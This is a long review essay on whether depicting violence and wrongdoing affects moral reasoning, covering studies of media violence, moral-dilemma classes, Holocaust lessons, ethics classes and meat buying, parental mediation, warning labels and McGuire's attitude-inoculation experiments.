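According to the model, people also learn scripts, which are remembered sequences of actions for a certain kind of situation, such as hitting someone who insults you. This is close to what Bandura meant by acquisition, and his experiments leave little doubt that children can learn such sequences by watching. But if repetition strengthened scripts, longer studies should find larger effects, and Drummond and colleagues found slightly smaller ones.

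### Children's reasoning about violence

Hull told *Scientific American* that violent games warp young people's sense of right and wrong. His meta-analysis can't test this because it covered only physical aggression.

In 1999 the communication researchers Marina Krcmar and Patti Valkenburg told 158 children 12 stories in which someone used violence, either with a justification or without one. The children said how wrong the violence was and explained why. Those who watched a lot of fantasy violence on television judged justified violence to be less wrong, while those who watched a lot of realistic violence judged it to be more wrong. Both groups gave less advanced reasons for their judgements.

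The result shows why researchers need to measure moral judgement and moral reasoning separately. If Krcmar and Valkenburg had recorded only the children's verdicts, realistic violence would have seemed to make children more opposed to violence, and fantasy violence would have seemed to make them less opposed. The children's explanations suggest that neither kind helped them think about violence. But this was a survey, and children who watch a lot of violence may have parents who talk with them less about right and wrong, which could also affect their reasoning.

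An experiment can rule out that explanation. Krcmar and Curtis (2003), in *Mental Models*, randomly assigned children aged 5 to 14 to three groups. One group watched an action programme in which an argument ended in violence, another watched a similar argument in which a character walked away, and the third watched nothing. The children then judged new stories about violence. Those who had seen the violent programme found violence more acceptable than those who had watched nothing, and gave less advanced reasons, such as appeals to authority or punishment.

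This is the most direct evidence that depicted violence can harm moral reasoning, but it comes from one experiment that used a short clip and tested the children straight afterwards. The researchers explain the result as a form of priming, so the clip may have brought simple ideas about violence to mind without changing the children's ability to reason morally. A child who can reason about the victim's feelings may not do so just after watching a hero win a fight.

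Surveys by other researchers have found similar patterns. In *Television and children's moral reasoning* (2009), Lemal and Van den Bulck report that children who watched more violent television preferred reasons based on authority when they judged violence, while those who watched more non-violent television preferred reasons that considered other people's perspectives.

Krcmar and Edward Vieira of Simmons College in Boston later surveyed 166 children aged 7 to 15 about video games. Children who played more violent games showed less sympathy and were more inclined to see some real violence as justified, though the trade site Gamasutra reports that the correlations were limited. In a Simmons press release, Vieira suggests that children, particularly boys, absorb a "sanitized message" that violence has no consequences. This would fit Bandura's finding that children copy an attacker who suffers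 no consequences about as much as one who receives praise. However, the survey did not compare games that show the consequences of violence with games that hide them.

Vieira and Krcmar's measure of exposure is also a problem. They multiplied a child's weekly hours of play by a number based on the age ratings of the child's favourite games, from one for games for small children to five for games rated 17 and over. A child who spends ten hours a week on a game for small children therefore gets the same score as a child who spends two hours on a violent game rated 17 and over. The results may partly reflect how much time children spend on games of any kind. Age ratings also take account of nudity and bad language, not just violence.

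Mirjana Bajovic of Brock University in Canada asked 13- and 14-year-olds about their gaming and assessed their stage of moral reasoning. She measured both at the same time, so her survey can't show a delay in moral development, although her publisher announced the results under the headline *Violent video games delay the development of moral judgement in teens*. Teenagers who reason at a lower stage may instead enjoy violent games more.

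### Guilt after playing a wrongdoer

In *Being Bad in a Video Game Can Make Us Morally Sensitive* (2014), Matthew Grizzard and colleagues tested whether the guilt players may feel after doing something cruel in a game could make them more sensitive to moral issues. They randomly assigned 185 people to play a shooting game or to recall something from their own lives. Half of the players played as terrorists and half as United Nations soldiers. Half of the memory group recalled something that had made them feel guilty, and the rest recalled something that had not.

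Participants who played as terrorists felt guiltier than those who played as soldiers. Both roles involved shooting people, so the difference came from the story around the violence. This fits Krcmar's point that a justification makes violence easier to accept. Grizzard and colleagues also asked players how much various considerations matter when they judge whether something is wrong. Players who felt guiltier gave more weight to harm and fairness, the values that a terrorist violates.

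This experiment is some of the best evidence that depicted wrongdoing can help, and its participants committed the wrong themselves, at least virtually. But it measured which values people said were important, rather than how well they reasoned or how they behaved. The researchers could also randomly assign roles but not guilt, so the people who felt guilty about shooting imaginary victims may have already cared more about harm. Tilo Hartmann and colleagues found in 2010 that unjustified violence in a game produced guilt in empathetic players, which suggests that the benefit may go mainly to people who already empathize with others and so need it least.

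The guilt also fades with repeated play. In a 2017 experiment, Grizzard and other colleagues had people play the same game on several days in a row, as either a terrorist or a soldier. Playing as a terrorist caused less guilt each time. When the players then played as terrorists in a different game, those with more practice at the role felt less guilty there too. This is a form of desensitisation, but the experiment did not test whether the players would feel less guilty about harming a real person.

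## Discussing moral dilemmas and historical atrocities in class

Teachers can pause after describing a theft or a massacre to ask students whether it was wrong and why, whereas films, novels and games usually leave the audience to decide. From the 1960s on, Kohlberg and his colleagues tested whether hearing and discussing moral arguments moves people to higher stages of moral reasoning. Later researchers studied Holocaust lessons and university ethics classes, and measured attitudes, donations to charity and what students bought for lunch.

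### Hearing a better argument

Kohlberg's colleague Eliot Turiel published the first experimental test of the stage theory in 1966. He identified each child's main stage of reasoning, then presented arguments on both sides of moral dilemmas. Some children heard arguments from one stage below their own, some from one stage above and some from two stages above, while a control group heard none. If people move through the stages in order, arguments from one stage above should change children the most, because children should already see the flaws in lower arguments and find arguments from two stages above too hard to follow.

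Turiel concluded that his results fit this prediction. In *A Critical Appraisal of the Educational and Psychological Perspectives on Moral Discussion* (1981), the psychologist Marvin Berkowitz pointed out that the children had barely advanced. The control group's scores fell, and Turiel counted the resulting gap between the groups as a gain. Children who heard lower-stage arguments also slipped back somewhat in relative terms, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that people recognise the flaws in reasoning they have outgrown. Turiel later criticised the study himself.

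Two experiments published in 1973 tested the idea again. Tracy and Cross found that people advanced after hearing arguments one stage above their own, but nobody heard arguments from any other stage, so the experiment could not show that one stage up works best. Keasey compared different levels. A day later, people who had heard arguments from one stage up had advanced the most, but in a group tested after two weeks, those who had heard such arguments had gained no more than the others. The people tested after a day may have been repeating what they had just heard. All these experiments used a single session, which Berkowitz thought was too little to expect real development.

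To study why higher-stage arguments might appeal to people, James Rest, who later designed the Defining Issues Test, asked participants to restate statements from each stage in their own words and rank them. According to Berkowitz, Rest found that people usually preferred the highest stage he showed them, but understood only the kinds of reasoning they already used to a substantial degree. Of those who already did some of their reasoning above their main stage, 84 per cent understood statements from above that stage, compared with 30 per cent of the rest. Textbooks instead reported that people understand reasoning one stage above their own and prefer the highest stage they can understand.

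So people can like an argument without understanding it, and they may also like it for its style. Moran and Joniak found in 1979 that people preferred lower-stage statements to higher-stage ones when the lower-stage statements were worded more elaborately.

### A dilemma class

Kohlberg thought teachers taught values whether they meant to or not. He recalled his son saying in second grade that he didn't want to be one of the bad boys, by which he meant the boys who didn't put their books back and got yelled at. The teacher probably meant only to keep the room tidy, but the boy learned a stage 1 lesson about what makes someone bad.

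Kohlberg's student Moshe Blatt tried a different approach, which he and Kohlberg described in a 1975 paper. Crain recounts one of Blatt's classes at a Sunday school. Blatt told the children about a Mr Jones, whose son was badly hurt and needed to get to hospital. Mr Jones had no car, so he asked to borrow a stranger's. The stranger refused because he had an important appointment, and Mr Jones took the car by force. Blatt then asked the children whether Mr Jones should have done that.

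One boy thought that Mr Jones had a good reason, and that the stranger could be charged with murder if the son died. Another child objected that the stranger had broken no law. The first boy still felt that the stranger had done something wrong, but could no longer say what. According to Kohlberg's theory, this kind of conflict pushes people to think harder and eventually reach the next stage. Blatt then told the boy that the stranger's refusal was legal but morally wrong, by God's law. Crain thinks Blatt should have asked another question instead, so that the boy could work out the distinction himself.

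Blatt met a group of sixth graders once a week for 12 weeks to discuss moral dilemmas, and more than half of them moved up a full stage of moral reasoning. Later classes have not consistently matched that result. Crain reports that these classes, some of them longer, usually produced gains of a third of a stage or less, though still more than in control groups. The students who said they were most interested in Blatt's discussions also advanced the most. Engagement may help, or children who were about to advance may have found the discussions more interesting.

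Blatt was an enthusiast who knew the theory well, so his results might not transfer to ordinary schools. Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues (1977) tested this in *Secondary School Moral Discussion Programmes Led by Social Studies Teachers* by having regular teachers lead the discussions. Students advanced substantially in some classrooms but not in others. They were more likely to advance in classes that held more discussions.

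Educators had concluded from Turiel's experiment that a teacher should argue one stage above the class. Hardly any teachers could follow this rule, because a class contains students at several stages and scoring even one student's remarks takes training. Berkowitz, who had scored more than a thousand moral interviews, thought it unrealistic to expect this of teachers. Alan Lockwood suggested in a 1978 review that teachers in these programmes probably just made somewhat more sophisticated points than their students. The gains in these classes are therefore weak evidence for the one-stage-up rule, and may have come from the students arguing with each other.

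### Working on each other's reasons

Berkowitz, John Gibbs and John Broughton tested discussion without a teacher. They paired undergraduates by stage of moral reasoning and left each pair alone to discuss written dilemmas five times over about two months. The students who advanced most had a partner about a third of a stage above them. For a student at stage 3, this meant a partner who was mainly at stage 3 but did at least a fifth of his reasoning at stage 4. Students with a partner two-thirds of a stage to a full stage above them gained less, as did students with a partner at their own stage and those who had no discussions. The researchers suggested that the best partner shares most of the student's reasoning and adds something new.

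Berkowitz and Gibbs then looked at what students say to each other. In a 1983 paper they described transactive discussion, in which each person responds to the other's reasons as well as stating their own. Some transactive remarks only restate the other person's reasoning or ask for more of it, as when one child asks another, "Why do you think it's murder?" Others change the reasoning by finding a flaw in it, extending it or combining it with a different idea. The child who told Blatt's student that the stranger had broken no law was pointing out a flaw in his argument. Berkowitz and Gibbs found more remarks of this second kind in pairs where a student later advanced than in pairs where neither did.

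There is a good reason to think that such remarks might matter more than hearing a better argument. Rest's participants often turned a higher-stage argument back into the terms of their own stage, so they could hear it without noticing that it was different. It is harder to do this with an objection to something you have just said. The objection also doesn't need to come from someone at a higher stage. Walker and Lombrozo's experiments with stories point the same way, since children who had to explain a story's events did better on tests of its moral than children whom the experimenter simply told the moral. (Researchers have also trained language models on explanations of ethical choices, to compare their effect with that of examples alone.)

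But Berkowitz and Gibbs did not randomly assign pairs to argue transactively or to take turns stating opinions. Students who can critique a partner's argument may already be moving toward the next stage of moral reasoning, so the finding doesn't establish that transactive discussion causes the improvement.

### Do the programmes work?

*Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* (1985), by Andre Schlaefli, James Rest and Stephen Thoma, is the largest early synthesis and covers 55 studies that used the Defining Issues Test. The participants ranged from junior high school students to adults, and the programmes lasted from a few hours to a year. Dilemma discussions produced modest gains, as did psychological development programmes, which encourage students to reflect on themselves and their relationships. Ordinary courses in the humanities and social studies did much less, although history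 and literature often depict wrongdoing. This comparison suggests that reading about wrongdoing does little for moral reasoning unless the class also argues about it, but the researchers did not randomly assign students to programme types.

Programmes of about 3 to 12 weeks worked best, and adults gained more than younger people. The analysis can't show how dilemma discussion affects young children, because they can't read well enough to take the test.

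A higher score may also overstate how much students' moral reasoning has improved. Students in a dilemma class spend weeks on stories much like those in the test, and hear which considerations their teacher takes seriously. They could learn to pick the right items without reasoning any better about their own lives. If people prefer statements with elaborate wording, as Moran and Joniak found, a class that improves students' vocabulary could also raise their scores. A control group that spent the same weeks debating nonmoral topics would help separate these explanations.

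The test may not even measure stages. In *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, Hofmann, Miller and Epstein repeated a 1978 analysis that had found the expected order of stages in people's answers. They tested 234 people in three age groups, with a more representative group of adults than the original, and found no clear evidence of that order. If the test doesn't measure stages, it could still distinguish more sophisticated respondents from less sophisticated ones, but "moving up a stage" would misdescribe what a class achieves.

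The cultural objection to Kohlberg's scale applies to these programmes too. A discussion that moves a student from reasoning about care and loyalty to reasoning about law counts as a success by definition, though a parent from a culture that prizes loyalty might reasonably see the change as a loss. Much of the evidence is also decades old.

### Lessons about the Holocaust

Facing History and Ourselves, an American programme, teaches about real wrongdoing rather than an imaginary case like that of Mr Jones, where people can disagree about whether he did wrong. Students study how ordinary people came to take part in the Holocaust, or to stand by while it happened, and teachers connect the history to the choices students make in their own lives.

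Dennis Barr and colleagues published a randomised trial of the programme in 2015. Most of the students were 10th graders, aged about 15 or 16. Teachers in one group attended a seminar that typically lasted five days, received books and coaching, and taught the material during the 2007–2008 school year. Teachers in the other group waited a year and meanwhile taught history or English as usual. The teacher results in the table come from *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Professional Development for Interdisciplinary Civic Education*, a review by the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government body that rates education research. The student results come from the summary in Bowen and Kisida's *Never Again* (2019).

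| Group | Outcome | Did the programme help? |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Historical thinking skills | Yes |
| Students | Belief that they can make a difference as citizens | Yes |
| Students | Tolerance of people with different social or political views | Yes |
| Students | Sense of civic responsibility | No clear effect |
| Students | Civic participation | No clear effect |
| Students | Social or ethical awareness | No clear effect |
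| Teachers | Confidence in teaching topics such as tolerance and deliberation (eight measures) | Yes, on all eight |
| Teachers | Professional support; sense of accomplishment | Yes |
| Teachers | Emotional exhaustion; detachment from students | No clear effect |

The programme did not clearly improve social or ethical awareness, the closest of these outcomes to moral reasoning. Students also did not take a larger part in civic life. *See Our Impact*, on Facing History & Ourselves' own website, describes the findings of this trial and another as "meaningful and significant" but does not mention these null results in its summary.

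The positive results are also less secure than they first appeared. The What Works Clearinghouse gave the trial its top rating in 2016, when it listed only the teacher outcomes. A new review in May 2026 concluded that the trial did not meet the Clearinghouse's standards, because it had not satisfied the requirement that the groups in the analysis be equivalent. The students' greater tolerance could therefore partly reflect differences between the groups from the start. The trial also compared trained, well-supported teachers with teachers who carried on as usual, so it can't separate the effect of learning about an atrocity from the effect of better teaching.

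Bowen and Kisida came closer to isolating the effect of the depiction itself. They studied 865 students from 15 schools who were due to visit the Holocaust Museum Houston. They surveyed each student either a week before the visit or a week after, depending on whether the student's birthday fell on an odd or even date. The visit lasted two and a half hours and included survivors' testimony and a railcar of the type that carried Jews to their deaths. Guides stressed that people at the time could choose to help, take part or look away. Most students had already had about a week of lessons on the Holocaust, so the experiment measured what the visit and another lesson or two added.

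The students who had made the visit knew more about the Holocaust (d = 0.28) and were more inclined to put protecting civil liberties ahead of order (d = 0.17), but they scored lower on religious tolerance (d = −0.18). Empathy, sense of civic duty, support for free speech and willingness to stand up for victims did not change significantly. Bowen and Kisida also gave every student $5 and let them donate some of it anonymously to a human rights charity. Students gave an average of $1.96 after the visit and $1.97 before it.

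Neither attitude result is strong. Bowen and Kisida tested many outcomes, and the fall in religious tolerance was no longer significant at the usual level when they scored the answers differently. They suggest that younger students and those from less educated families account for the fall. The evidence for family education is reasonable, since the effect was −0.32 among students without a college-educated parent and −0.05 among the others. The gap between middle and high school students (−0.23 against −0.10) is small enough to be due to chance.

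A fall in tolerance would still be worrying, because lessons about persecution are meant to increase it. Students may have come to see religious groups as more separate and hostile, though the experiment did not test this. In interviews that Geoffrey Short published in 2005, secondary school students said they had learned a lot about the brutality of genocide but struggled to apply it to current events. They may have had the same difficulty as the younger children who thought a story about tolerance was about three-legged dogs.

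### From reasoning to conduct

Kohlberg expected people to behave more consistently at higher stages, because principles and laws change less than other people's feelings do. According to Crain, the evidence, for instance on cheating, supports this view but is not clear-cut. In the 1960s, students who joined the Free Speech Movement protests at Berkeley reasoned at higher stages than students who didn't. Researchers did not find this difference in some other protests, perhaps because those did not raise questions of principle.

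The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that professors of ethics, despite their practice at moral reasoning, behaved no better than other professors. They compared the two groups on such things as donating to charity, answering students' emails, keeping in touch with their mothers and stealing library books. Philosophers were much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is wrong, but reported eating it about as often. This fits Haidt's view that people mostly use moral reasoning to justify what they already feel. But we can't tell from this comparison between professions how the ethicists would have behaved if they had studied something else.

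Experiments could settle whether these discussions change students' behaviour, but few measure it. A 2017 meta-analysis of ethics teaching in the sciences did not assess behaviour because nearly all the studies it found had measured reasoning, attitudes or knowledge of professional standards.

### Ethics classes and meat

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, examined students' meat purchases. They chose meat because tills record each purchase and because most philosophers who write about eating meat agree that North Americans should eat less of it from factory farms. Cokelet and Singer expected students to buy less meat after studying the question. Schwitzgebel, who had found no difference among professors, expected no detectable change.

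The experiment took place in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. In about half of the discussion groups, students read a ten-page article against eating factory-farmed meat and discussed it for 50 minutes. They could also watch an 11-minute video that included footage from factory farms. The other groups did the same with an article and a video about giving to charity. About a week later, 43 per cent of students in the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent in the charity groups.

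The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts from 495 of the students. Before the class, 52 per cent of purchases of at least $4.99 in both groups contained meat. Afterwards the figure fell to 45 per cent among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52 per cent among the others. A second test, in which the researchers sent students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, found no effect. In both groups, 10 per cent of those who redeemed the voucher chose a meal without meat. But only a third of the students redeemed their vouchers, and the confidence interval (about six percentage points either way) only just excludes a fall in meat purchases as large as the one in the receipts.

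The students in the meat groups may have been influenced by their teachers rather than by the argument. All of those groups had vegetarian teaching assistants, and some of the assistants told students what they ate. The reading on charity did not have a similar effect. Students who had read that buying luxuries is wrong were slightly less inclined than the others to say they would avoid buying them.

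A second experiment, with 730 students, addressed some of these doubts. Most of the teaching assistants weren't vegetarians, and only half of the groups saw the factory-farm video. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports that agreement with the claim that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent. The video had no detectable effect on agreement. It also didn't increase the share of students who anonymously pledged to avoid such meat for 24 hours, which was 36 per cent with the video and 41 per cent without it.

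This study compares showing a wrong with only discussing it unusually directly, at least for readers who accept that factory farming is wrong. Reading and argument changed students' stated opinions as much without the footage as with it. The video may have had more effect on what they bought. The share of all purchases that contained meat fell from 30 to 21 per cent in the groups that saw it, and from 30 to 25 per cent in the groups that didn't. However, only 113 students had usable receipts, too few to show that the two falls really differed. The share stayed at about 30 per cent among 226 students who were not in the courses, though the researchers did not randomly choose who took the courses.

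The change may not last. Andrew Jalil and two colleagues gave economics students at another Californian college a talk of about 55 minutes on meat, climate change and health. The share of the students' meals containing meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent, then slowly returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the year. Schwitzgebel and his co-authors could follow their students only for weeks or a few months.

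These experiments show that an ordinary class can change what students do, but none of them measured the quality of students' reasoning. The students could have reasoned their way to a new conclusion, felt sorry for the animals or copied their classmates. The share of students who took the 24-hour pledge ranged from 5 to 79 per cent between discussion groups, which suggests that classmates had some influence. The students' stated views did not predict their behaviour well. Schwitzgebel and colleagues found that, after the class, meat was in 20 per cent of purchases by students who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical and 26 per cent of purchases by students who did not.

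## Sheltering, talking and forewarning: parents' rules and McGuire's experiments

Researchers call parents' rules about what a child may watch, or for how long, restrictive mediation. Active mediation means discussing the content with the child, for instance whether the violence in a programme is realistic or acceptable. In co-viewing, parent and child watch together without discussing the content. As *A matter of style* points out, rules work by reducing how much violence a child sees, and conversation by changing how that violence affects the child.

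Most studies of mediation measured children's aggression or viewing habits. In separate experiments starting around 1960, the American psychologist William McGuire tested how well people hold on to beliefs they have rarely heard challenged. Neither line of research measured the quality of moral reasoning.

### Rules, conversation and shared viewing

The communication researcher Amy Nathanson surveyed 394 parents and children for *Identifying and explaining the relationship between parental mediation and children's aggression* (1999). The children were in second to sixth grade, and those whose parents restricted violent television or discussed it critically tended to be less aggressive.

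Later results have been less consistent. Collier, Coyne and colleagues (2016), in *Does Parental Mediation of Media Influence Child Outcomes?*, pooled 57 studies of four outcomes: media use, aggression, substance use and sexual behaviour. In the table, a negative correlation means that children showed less of the outcome if their parents used more of that type of mediation.

| Type of mediation | Outcome | Average correlation |
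|---|---|---|
| Restrictive | All four combined | −0.06 |
| Shared viewing | All four combined | 0.09 |
| Active | All four combined | Not significant |
| Active | Aggression | −0.08 |
| Active | Sexual behaviour | −0.06 |
| Active | Substance use | −0.11 |

These correlations are very small. The one between active mediation and aggression is about the same size as the disputed link between violent games and aggression, but in the opposite direction. The combined figures are also hard to interpret because they include media use. Rules against watching television should reduce viewing almost by definition, and families who watch together probably watch more.

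### Parents react to the children they have

These correlations can't show what a parent's rules achieve, because parents make rules in response to how their children already behave. Suppose that 20 of the 100 children in a school get into ten fights a month each. Their parents ban violent programmes, which reduces this to eight fights each. The other 80 have no such rules and get into one fight a month each. A researcher who surveys the school afterwards will find that children with rules fight eight times as often as children without them, even though the rules reduced fighting.

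The bias can also make mediation look better than it is. Parents who explain what is wrong with a violent scene probably also explain why a child shouldn't hit his sister, and a calm child is easier to talk to. Li and colleagues (2019) found in a meta-analysis that adolescents' self-control predicted how their parents later treated them, with a correlation of 0.155. That correlation is for parenting in general, not rules about media, but it is larger than any in the table above.

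Nathanson's 2002 survey of adolescents has the same problem. Those whose parents restricted violent or sexual programmes liked the programmes more and watched them more often with friends. The rules may have caused this, or parents may have made the rules because their children already liked such programmes.

### Commenting on the violence

Experiments avoid this problem. In 2000 Nathanson and Joanne Cantor published an experiment in which second to sixth graders watched a violent Woody Woodpecker cartoon. They asked some of the children to think about the feelings of Woody's victim. Boys who watched without this request showed stronger aggressive tendencies afterwards than boys who had seen no cartoon, but boys asked to think about the victim did not. The cartoon had no such effect on girls.

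The request is a clear case of framing because both groups saw the same attack. It also gave the boys a reason to object to the attack that was unrelated to punishment. But not every comment works. In *Parental Evaluative Mediation Used to Lessen Behavior* (1995), a master's thesis, preschoolers watched violent film scenes alone, with a parent who discussed them, or with a parent who didn't. The thesis reports no significant differences in how aggressively they played afterward. Preschoolers may be too young to benefit, or ten minutes of group play may be too short to reveal a difference.

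### Lessons in watching television

Some schools run media literacy programmes, which teach children to view media critically. Jeong, Cho and Hwang (2012), in *Media Literacy Interventions*, pooled 51 such programmes and found an average benefit of d = 0.37, with larger benefits from programmes that had more sessions. However, this average combines outcomes such as knowledge about the media with attitudes and behaviour, and a child can learn how a stunt works without becoming less likely to hit someone.

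Larry and Sharon Rosenkoetter of Oregon State University ran one of the longer programmes. They gave 20-minute lessons over a school year, twice a week until January and once a week after that. They thought earlier programmes had failed because each lasted less than four hours in total. According to Oregon State University, the team tried to get children to criticise what they watched for themselves instead of telling them the right answers. In one lesson, they stopped a Donald Duck cartoon every 20 seconds so the class could analyse what had just happened. In another, a police officer surprised the children by telling them he hadn't shot a criminal in 15 years on the force.

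In the first year's results, girls watched much less violent television. Boys watched about as much as before, but reports of their aggression at school fell, especially for the more aggressive boys. If both results are real, the lessons worked on girls partly by reducing exposure, as a rule might, and on boys by changing how they responded to what they saw. In a second, larger study, violent viewing fell by 18 per cent among both sexes, and children identified less with violent superheroes (Medical Xpress, 2009). Boys' viewing fell in the second study but not in the first, which is a reason not to rely much on the difference between the sexes.

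The German psychologists Barbara Krahé and Robert Busching followed pupils for much longer. *Breaking the vicious cycle of media violence use and aggression* (2015) covers 627 seventh and eighth graders, some of whom took a five-week course aimed at reducing their use of violent media. The pupils who took the course reported less use of violent media than the others 7, 18 and 30 months later. They reported less physical aggression at 18 months, but not at 30. The course had no effect on relational aggression (hurting people through their relationships, for example by spreading rumours) at these later follow-ups.

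All of these results are self-reported, and pupils who had spent five weeks hearing about the harm of violent media may have under-reported their use of it. Krahé's summary of the project describes the pupils as randomly assigned, but also describes the control group as a matched sample from a larger survey. If the groups were matched rather than randomly assigned, they may have differed from the start in ways the researchers didn't measure.

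The project also measured how acceptable pupils found aggression, which is a form of moral judgement. In only one subgroup, pupils who used violent media less after the course later found aggression less acceptable. The 2015 paper identifies this subgroup as the pupils who were less aggressive at the start, but Krahé's summary identifies it as the more aggressive ones. Until someone resolves that contradiction, the finding is weak evidence that the course changed anyone's moral judgement.

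### A lesson that backfired

Sahara Byrne randomly assigned 156 fourth and fifth graders to three groups in an experiment published in 2009. Two groups had the same lesson, designed to reduce the harmful effects of media violence, and one of them then did an exercise that made the children think about what they had learned. The third was a control group. Byrne measured four times how willing the children were to use aggression. After watching violent material, children who had done the exercise became less willing, while those who had only the lesson became more willing. The results suggested that the increase might last.

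The difference probably came mostly from what the children did with the lesson. Both groups received the same content, and the extra time the exercise took can't fully explain the result. This fits Walker and Lombrozo's results with stories, where explaining worked better than being told. The successful Oregon lessons also had children find the faults in a programme themselves.

The reason the lesson alone made children more aggressive is less clear. A lesson about media violence has to describe or show some of it, and a child who pays more attention to the fighting than to the criticism has just had more exposure. In their review *Influence of Media Violence on Youth*, Craig Anderson and colleagues similarly conclude that media literacy lessons by themselves are unsuccessful, and that counterattitudinal interventions, in which children argue against a view they hold, look more promising.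 But they describe the research as sparse, and Byrne's study is a single experiment with about 50 children in each group.

Duration probably matters too. Jeong and colleagues found that it did across many programmes, and the Rosenkoetters' lessons lasted most of a year. Nobody has run an experiment that separates the effect of duration from the effect of requiring children to argue, by comparing short and long courses with and without that requirement.

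### Does prohibition attract?

Opponents of restriction often warn that forbidding something makes it more attractive. Psychologists call this the forbidden fruit effect and usually explain it by reactance, an unpleasant feeling people get when someone limits their freedom, which makes them want that freedom back. A warning could also have the opposite effect and put people off, which is called the tainted fruit effect.

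Brad Bushman and Angela Stack tested the two in 1996 by having American college students read descriptions of invented films, some with warning labels. Wren's *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit* summarises their three experiments. Warnings made violent films more appealing, especially when the warnings came from the US Surgeon General. The effect was stronger among people who agreed with statements such as "if I am told what to do, I often do the opposite". Films labelled as violent attracted people more if the label also advised viewer discretion. This supports reactance, because both labels disclosed the violence but only one told viewers what to do.

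Marije Nije Bijvank and colleagues found a similar effect in children. HealthDay reports that 310 Dutch children aged 7 to 17 rated descriptions of invented video games. They wanted to play a game more when its age label was more restrictive, and violence warnings also attracted them, particularly the boys. Elly Konijn, one of the researchers, told Reuters that the age labels attracted even seven- and eight-year-olds, according to Fox News.

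But the labels in these experiments were unusually noticeable. Bushman and Stack printed theirs in capitals between asterisks, next to a one-paragraph description. In *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012) used the real covers of little-known DVDs and games, with the official Dutch labels at their normal size. They randomly assigned 657 pupils aged 9 to 11 or 13 to 15 to see covers with different labels or none, and asked them to rate how appealing each looked on a ten-point scale.

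Age labels made no difference. Covers averaged 6.01 when the label meant the pupil was too young, 6.02 when the pupil was old enough, and 6.00 when there was no label. Warnings about violence, sex and bad language put the younger children off slightly, lowering their average from 6.45 to 6.12. Even the 270 pupils who most disliked rules and most enjoyed excitement showed no forbidden fruit effect. The experiment was large enough to detect, almost certainly, an effect of the size earlier studies had found in young people.

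Pupils may have overlooked the small labels, though the younger children's reaction to the warnings shows that some noticed them. *Forbidden or Promising Fruit* (Decock and Van Looy, 2011) also used realistic covers and found that labels did attract 12- to 17-year-olds, but not adults. Its participants, only 41 in all, chose between pairs of covers up to 240 times. The same six pictures kept reappearing with different labels, so the labels would have been hard to ignore. Gosselt and colleagues' larger experiment is closer to what happens in a shop.

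Decock and Van Looy also wanted to know whether a label attracts people because it forbids a game or because it promises violence. They took the lack of an effect on adults as evidence for the pull of the forbidden, since a promise of violence should attract adults too. But the label for violent content, which forbids nothing, attracted the minors as much as the age label did. The experiment also included only 21 adults, too few to rule out a modest effect on them.

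Labels are a weak form of prohibition. A 1992 experiment by Simmons came closer to testing a real ban. Students ranked a rock album higher if they had read that it was the only one declared legally obscene in Britain, but the study had just 65 participants and measured only interest. People also don't always act on their curiosity or unease. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*, a meta-analysis of trigger warnings found that people viewed distressing material at about the same rate with a warning as without one.

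So a conspicuous warning can make people curious about violent material, while an ordinary age label probably doesn't. None of these experiments tested whether children whose parents kept violent games out of the house later played more of them or judged violence differently.

### Beliefs that nobody challenges

McGuire studied a different danger of sheltering. People mostly avoid arguments against what they believe, he thought, so they become very confident in their beliefs without learning to defend them. He compared such a person to someone who has grown up in a germ-free environment and falls ill at the first serious infection. A vaccine protects by exposing the body to a weakened germ, and weak arguments might likewise prepare a person for strong ones. Psychologists call this method attitude inoculation. (Inoculation prompting, a technique for training language models, shares the name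 but works differently.)

To test the idea, McGuire needed beliefs that people had hardly ever heard anyone dispute. He chose what he called cultural truisms, such as the belief that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. In an experiment published in 1961, he and Demetrios Papageorgis prepared people for an attack on such beliefs with either a supportive defence, which gave reasons for the belief, or a refutational defence, which described some arguments against it and explained why they were wrong. The refutational defence gave considerable protection against a strong attack, while the supportive defence gave little.

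McGuire (1961) extended this result the same year in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*. He tested 168 psychology students at the University of Illinois on four truisms: the one about brushing teeth, and the claims that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray, that everyone should see a doctor once a year, and that penicillin has almost always benefited mankind. He told the students he was developing a test of analytic thinking. They read passages of about 600 words and underlined the most important clause in each paragraph, which kept them reading closely and hid the purpose of the experiment.

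For the belief about yearly check-ups, a supportive passage explained that doctors could catch illnesses early. A refutational passage raised the objection that check-ups for everyone would swamp medical facilities, then answered it. An attack developed such objections at length and presented them as the findings of modern research. Some attacks used the objections the student had just seen refuted, and others used new ones, such as the claim that check-ups turn people into hypochondriacs. The students then rated their agreement with statements about each belief from 1 to 15.

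| What students read | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the belief | 12.44 |
| Attack only | 9.94 |
| Supportive defence, then attack | 10.54 |
| Refutation, then attack with the same objections | 12.16 |
| Refutation, then attack with new objections | 9.96 |
| Both defences, then attack with the same objections | 11.51 |
| Both defences, then attack with new objections | 11.25 |

A single attack lowered agreement by 2.5 points. The supportive defence made no significant difference to this fall. Refutation prevented nearly all of it when the attack repeated objections students had seen refuted, but none of it when the objections were new. Combining the two defences prevented about half of the fall caused by new objections. McGuire had predicted this, arguing that people ignore reasons for something they consider obvious until they learn that somebody disputes it. But students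 who had both defences also read twice as much in favour of the belief, so the amount of material may have contributed.

Among students who read a defence but no attack, agreement averaged 13.48 after the supportive defence and 11.30 after the refutation. This advantage disappeared when students also read an attack, so measuring beliefs only before the attack would have wrongly suggested that giving only supporting reasons worked better.

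### How good a test of sheltering is it?

These experiments test the case against sheltering more cleanly than studies of parents do. The beliefs came from an environment with almost no opposing arguments, so every student started out sheltered from them. McGuire, rather than the students or their families, decided who would hear an objection first. He also separated the effect of hearing only good reasons from the effect of hearing bad reasons along with an answer to them. Studies of parental rules can't separate these effects, because strict parents differ from lenient ones in many other ways.

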